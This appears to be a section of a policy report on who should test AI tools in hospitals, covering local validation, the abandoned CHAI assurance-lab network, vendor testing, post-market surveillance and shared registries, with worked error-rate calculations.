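**An error in one language** can barely change the average. Suppose the tool also writes take-home instructions for patients, and 4% of the 2,000 patients receive them in Portuguese. If the new version gets a dose wrong in 10% of these, eight patients a week receive dangerous instructions, but the overall error rate rises by only 0.4 percentage points. Li tested a similar case, a mild decline in only one topic. A monitor that combined all topics never detected the decline at any of the three sampling rates tried, but one that tracked each topic separately could.

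Staff reports are a poor safeguard here because the nurse who hands over the instructions may not read Portuguese, and the patient may not know what dose the doctor intended. If one in ten Portuguese instructions has a wrong dose, a targeted test of only 30 would have a 96% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.9³⁰ = 0.96), provided the hospital has someone who can read them.

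## Who should do the testing

The targeted tests that would catch a missing stop date take clinicians' time, and every hospital with the same product needs much the same tests. Some researchers want each hospital to run its own tests and keep repeating them. Others want shared laboratories or registries to test for many hospitals, vendors to test and publish the results, or regulators to monitor how products perform after sale.

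### Testing at every hospital

Developers usually test a prediction model at one or a few outside hospitals, often ones whose data happened to be available, and people then treat it as safe anywhere. Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023) object to this practice in *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation*, because many models use information about how a hospital delivers care, which differs from place to place. They would want to know how a model that predicts readmissions could do equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai.

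Some argue that each hospital should test a model on its own data before using it and regularly afterward, because patients, clinical practice and the way staff use the model's answers all change. Performance can also fall when a model moves from the laboratory to the ward. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* (Conteh, Kapucu and colleagues, 2026) describes a program for diagnosing COVID-19 that had an AUROC above 0.95 on public data but about 0.70 in use at several hospitals.

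The proposal to replace outside tests altogether probably goes too far for a product on general sale. *From bedside to bench*, a paper on predictive AI research, calls external validation essential for any tool meant for use beyond the place that developed it. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) notes, much as Youssef and colleagues do, that patients and measurements vary between hospitals and change over time, so one good result proves little. This variation is also a reason to test in more places. *Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap in Perioperative Pulmonary and Respiratory Complications* suggests matching the tests to the planned use. A hospital that builds a tool for its own wards may need only local tests, but a vendor with hundreds of customers should know how much results vary among them.

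Youssef and colleagues wrote about models that predict something the hospital later learns, such as whether a patient came back, and their plan includes adjusting the model to local data. But a hospital that buys a summary tool has to pay people to read the summaries, and it usually can't retrain the model if the results are poor. It can still change a template, delay an update or switch the tool off.

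### How many hospitals test now

The main national figures come from American Hospital Association surveys and cover predictive programs such as sepsis scores. In 2023, 65% of the hospitals surveyed, or 1,696, used such programs in their record systems, according to MedTech Dive. Of these, 61% had evaluated them for accuracy on their own data. Only 44% had checked for bias, a figure the Association of Health Care Journalists also reports in *Hospitals don't always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says*. So about 660 hospitals used predictive programs without reporting a local accuracy check (1,696 × 0.39).

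*Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) covers the 2024 round. This data brief from ASTP, the federal health technology office, reports that 71% of hospitals had predictive AI in their record system, up from 66% a year earlier. Conteh and colleagues report that 70.7% of hospitals with predictive AI assessed its accuracy and 56.9% assessed bias, which would be a clear improvement on 2023 if the questions were the same.

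They also report that only 58.1% of US hospitals monitored AI after launch in 2024. This number needs care. Conteh and colleagues took it from another study and don't make clear whether it includes hospitals that had no predictive AI to monitor. If it does, the picture is much better:

share of hospitals with predictive AI that monitored it = 58.1 ÷ 71 = 82%

The review also handles some other figures carelessly, at one point describing 47.4% as a majority. The safest estimate is that between 58% and 82% of hospitals with predictive AI did some monitoring. Conteh and colleagues add that most hospitals that monitored did not check continuously for drift.

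None of these figures shows whether hospitals check generated text, and use of generative AI has grown quickly since 2024. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement brought together leaders from several health organisations, and its *AI Monitoring* concludes that most health systems don't yet have the staff or money to monitor AI comprehensively. Most rely on manual audits and periodic reviews, and they have no settled method for monitoring generative AI.

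Small, rural and independent hospitals are less likely than others to use predictive AI and to test it locally for accuracy and bias. In 2024, 86% of hospitals that belonged to a health system used predictive AI, compared with 37% of independent ones, according to Healthcare Dive. Hospitals that used the leading electronic health record vendor were more likely both to use predictive AI and to test it.

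Testing also takes a small hospital more work per discharge, because the number of notes it has to read depends on the error rate it wants to rule out and hardly at all on its size. To rule out a serious-error rate above 1%, any hospital needs about 300 notes with no serious errors. At the pace estimated earlier, two clinicians checking 300 summaries fact by fact would spend about 720 hours. That is about two minutes per discharge for a hospital with 20,000 discharges a year and 43 minutes for one with 1,000.

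### The national laboratories that never opened

Hospitals could spread this cost by having an outside body test each product once for all of them. *A Nationwide Network of Health AI Assurance Laboratories* (Shah, Halamka and colleagues, 2024) proposes that government and industry set up a network of laboratories to do this. The laboratories would test models by agreed methods, share reports on them and monitor their performance over time. *Increased Use of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Calls for Development of Assurance Networks*, in Applied Clinical Trials, summarises the reasons: published studies judge models by different criteria, which makes them hard to compare, and many models fall outside regulation. The laboratories could also examine how well clinicians and a model work together, help developers fix faults, and list the results in a public national registry.

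The proposal is largely compatible with local testing. Nigam Shah of Stanford co-wrote both papers, which appeared online two months apart in late 2023. A laboratory could tell a small hospital which of five scribes makes the fewest serious errors on the same recordings, so the hospital would have to test only one. But a laboratory's result can't establish how well the product will work locally, as the very different alert thresholds for Epic's updated sepsis model showed.

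CHAI, whose leaders wrote the proposal, planned about 30 laboratories around the country. Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI's AI oversight ambitions falter with scrapped AI labs* reports that at a meeting in October 2024, about 80 people from member organisations were still asking who the customers would be, who would pay and how poorer hospitals would get the results. At the time, CHAI's chief executive, Brian Anderson, was telling reporters that two laboratories would be running by the end of the year.

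The closest CHAI came was a partnership in May 2025 between the company BeeKeeperAI and two medical schools, Mount Sinai's and Morehouse's, to test programs for chronic heart failure. The schools supplied patient data, and the developer would pay according to how much data the test needed, how long it took and how complex the model was. Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI collaborators open shop to validate algorithms* reported several limits at launch:

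- The service couldn't test a model on a particular hospital's own data.
- The vendor could decide whether to publish the results.
- No models were being tested or waiting for a test.

BeeKeeperAI's chief executive, Michael Blum, said another validation "could create waves" for a company that had already begun to sell its product. If vendors can choose whether to take a test and whether to publish the result, hospitals will mostly see good results. Mount Sinai had invested in BeeKeeperAI, although CHAI required testers to disclose conflicts of interest.

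By then CHAI had already changed direction. Anderson later told Fierce Healthcare that the laboratories had been a misstep, because members turned out to want help monitoring models after launch more than they wanted tests before purchase. One of the country's best-resourced hospitals had told Anderson that it was spending millions of dollars a year to oversee a handful of models. CHAI began to recommend companies that sell monitoring and governance software instead. In February 2026 it asked those companies to stop calling themselves CHAI-certified.

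The Trump administration objected to the whole arrangement. In the Washington Examiner's *Harnessing AI to make America healthy again*, Jim O'Neill, then deputy health secretary, and Marty Makary, then head of the FDA, accused the previous government of handing a regulator's job to a private group backed by large technology companies and hospital systems. They argued that such a group could hold back small companies that competed with its members, and that taxpayers shouldn't fund laboratories the government couldn't hold accountable. Anderson denied that CHAI was a gatekeeper. But their concern about competition is reasonable, since a laboratory at a big hospital might have to judge a rival to a product the hospital had helped develop.

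CHAI dropped the plan before its network had tested anything, so the failure doesn't show whether shared testing would work, though it is evidence about money, politics and demand. Smaller versions are still going ahead. The American Heart Association is working on one with the company Dandelion Health to test programs that predict heart disease and related conditions.

*Misaligned by design*, a proposal from the Nordic countries, would revive the idea without a new agency. Medicines regulators and the bodies that approve medical devices would host regional centers, and networks of general practices would supply cases and clinicians. An independent body, not the vendor, would decide whether a product had passed. Regional centers would suit language models particularly well because a test in English can't show whether a tool writes safe instructions in Danish. A regional center could test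 the tool in Danish once, so that each Danish hospital wouldn't have to.

### Leaving it to vendors and model providers

Only the vendor can test every version of a finished product before customers get it, and it has the prompt and retrieval software that hospitals seldom see. It can also spread the cost of testing across all its customers, as Canvas can with its rubrics.

Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026) give a model provider's view in *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health*, since nearly all of them work for Google. They want a product's developer to track drift and system stability, and the organisation that uses it to check whether it is safe in its own clinical work. They argue that hospitals could judge an AI product if they could see how its developer had tested it, just as doctors can judge a drug trial without running the laboratory. They accept that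 waiting for complaints and serious incidents is unlikely to be enough.

This division makes sense, but it depends on tests that the hospital can trust. Epic's performance figures for its first sepsis model were well above what outside researchers found. CHAI's model card sets what Anderson, quoted in Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI floats draft framework to certify AI assurance labs*, called "a minimum threshold around disclosure and transparency." Such disclosure helps, but a vendor could fill in every box truthfully and still have tested only easy cases.

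It would be better if hospitals or an independent body wrote the test cases and the vendor ran them on each version. Some of the cases should stay secret. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues warn that test questions can end up in a model's training data, which inflates its score. Vendors could also adjust their prompts until the model scored well on a published set.

The model provider can't do the testing alone. Google can test whether a new Gemini model summarises medical text accurately, but it doesn't know which notes a vendor's software will select or what the vendor will prompt the model to leave out.

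### Watching products after sale

The Paragon Health Institute, a US think tank, argues that regulators should put more effort into monitoring AI devices after they are sold. Its paper *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance* points out that some AI devices give different answers to the same input, and that such problems may appear only after the FDA's review. The FDA can order a manufacturer to study a device already on the market, but it has said that its authority is limited and that it lacks the resources to do much more.

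For devices that adapt as they see new data, Paragon proposes periodic retests on the manufacturer's original test data, with longer gaps between tests as long as the results stay stable. For devices with variation built into their design, such as those that use language models, it proposes that health systems pool summary figures on errors, safety events and declining performance in a shared registry. Hospitals wouldn't have to see the manufacturer's code, and the manufacturer wouldn't see patients' records. Paragon argues that this would cost much less than new test programs, which it says would favor rich health systems.

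Rerunning old test data would be cheap, but like any test on stored cases, it would miss a change in the patients. Paragon also expects manufacturers to join voluntarily, because a failure could bring lawsuits and damage their reputation. The same risks might make them reluctant to share bad results. Conteh and colleagues want monitoring after launch to be mandatory. FDA oversight and Paragon's plan both cover only medical devices, so neither would apply to most ordinary AI scribes and summary tools in the United States.

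### Registries and reporting networks

The most developed registry is in radiology, where the American College of Radiology runs Assess-AI to track how imaging AI performs in real use. *From plug-and-play to institution-calibrated radiology AI* (Awais and Rehman, 2026) presents it as one of a set of tools, along with software for testing models on a hospital's own data and a quality program for departments that use AI. The paper compares local results to an antibiogram, a hospital's table of which antibiotics work against its own bacteria. Doctors don't assume that another hospital's table applies to their patients.

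Radiology is a good place to start because a radiologist normally reports on each scan, and the registry can compare that report with the software's answer. Those reports can be wrong, and Awais and Rehman warn against assuming that a program that reads them is infallible. A registry for discharge summaries couldn't use the signed summaries in the same way, because they usually begin as the tool's drafts.

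ECRI, a patient safety nonprofit, is working on pooled reports and pooled measurement. It opened its problem-reporting network to AI errors in August 2026 (Taylor, *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors*, 2026). On 18 November its chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, announced a contract with the FDA to help develop a way to evaluate AI-enabled devices in real use. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) reports that ECRI is looking for hospitals to take part and that the network has begun to receive reports. Schabacker gave no timetable, contract value or names of participating hospitals, so the project, which also concerns devices, can't yet help a hospital choose a tool.

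Pooled reports could greatly speed up the discovery of a rare fault. In the invented case of the missing stop dates, staff at one hospital filed a report about once in ten weeks. If 50 hospitals of that size used the same version and sent their reports to one place:

reports per week = 50 × 0.1 = 5

An analyst could see the pattern within a week or two, provided that each report named the product and its version.

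Pooled error rates, however, can hide a problem at a single hospital. Suppose a tool makes serious errors in 0.5% of drafts at 49 hospitals but in 5% at the fiftieth, where an important type of note never reaches the model. If all the hospitals are the same size, the pooled rate is only 0.59%. Unless the registry reports each hospital's results separately, the fiftieth hospital has to find the fault itself.

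In October 2026, the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), the federal agency that studies the quality and safety of care, launched its Super Intelligence for Healthcare Improvement Initiative, using the Trump administration's term for AI. AHRQ (2026) presents it as a prize competition to transform healthcare evidence and data. The competition could produce useful methods, but checking the products hospitals have bought doesn't seem to be its purpose, so hospitals shouldn't count on it for that.

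### Which tests to share

Much of the testing is the same at every hospital that uses a product. In 2024, 80% of hospitals used predictive models from their record vendor, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Are hospitals actually using AI?*, so many were probably checking the same few products. The table shows a sensible way to divide the testing of a discharge summary tool.

| Task | Who should do it | Why |
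|---|---|---|
| Write test cases and agree on the answers | Clinicians from several hospitals, through a shared body | One set can serve every customer |
| Run each new version on those cases | The vendor, with outside checks | The vendor has the new version first |
| Watch for unannounced changes to the model | The vendor or a shared service | Every customer would get the same alarm |
| Check that the right notes reach the model | Each hospital | Records, templates and settings differ |
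| Measure how many errors doctors correct | Each hospital | It depends on workload, training and habit |
| Delay an update or switch the tool off | Each hospital | It is responsible for its patients |

To see how much sharing could save, suppose that 500 hospitals use the same tool. Writing the test cases takes the 919 hours that Canvas's clinicians needed, and each hospital also needs 40 hours for its own checks:

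every hospital does everything = 500 × (919 + 40) = 479,500 hours

shared cases, local checks = 919 + (500 × 40) = 20,919 hours

Sharing the testing would reduce the total hours by about 96%. Even if local checks took 240 hours at each hospital, the total would be about a fifth of what it would be if each hospital did all the testing itself.

An outside laboratory can't do the local checks. IHI gives the example of a program that predicted readmissions for heart failure and passed the usual AUC threshold. The hospital's oversight committee asked about the patients the program flagged and learned that it was right less than half the time. Staff who get ten alerts a week and see only one or two of those patients return will soon ignore the alerts. Schabacker also wants hospitals to audit how often clinicians who review AI-read X-rays catch a serious mistake.

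A hospital without data scientists can still do the essential testing. Awais and Rehman suggest that radiology departments in this position assemble a representative set of local cases before launch, compare the AI's output with an accepted standard, and then track how often radiologists overrule it. For a summary tool that has already passed a good shared test, the hospital might start with 30 of its own charts. Thirty charts can't rule out a rare error, but they can reveal faults in the local set-up, which tend to affect many patients. If one chart in ten has a type of note that never reaches the model, a random sample of 30 has about a 96% chance of including at least one, the same chance that the 30 Portuguese instructions had of including a wrong dose.
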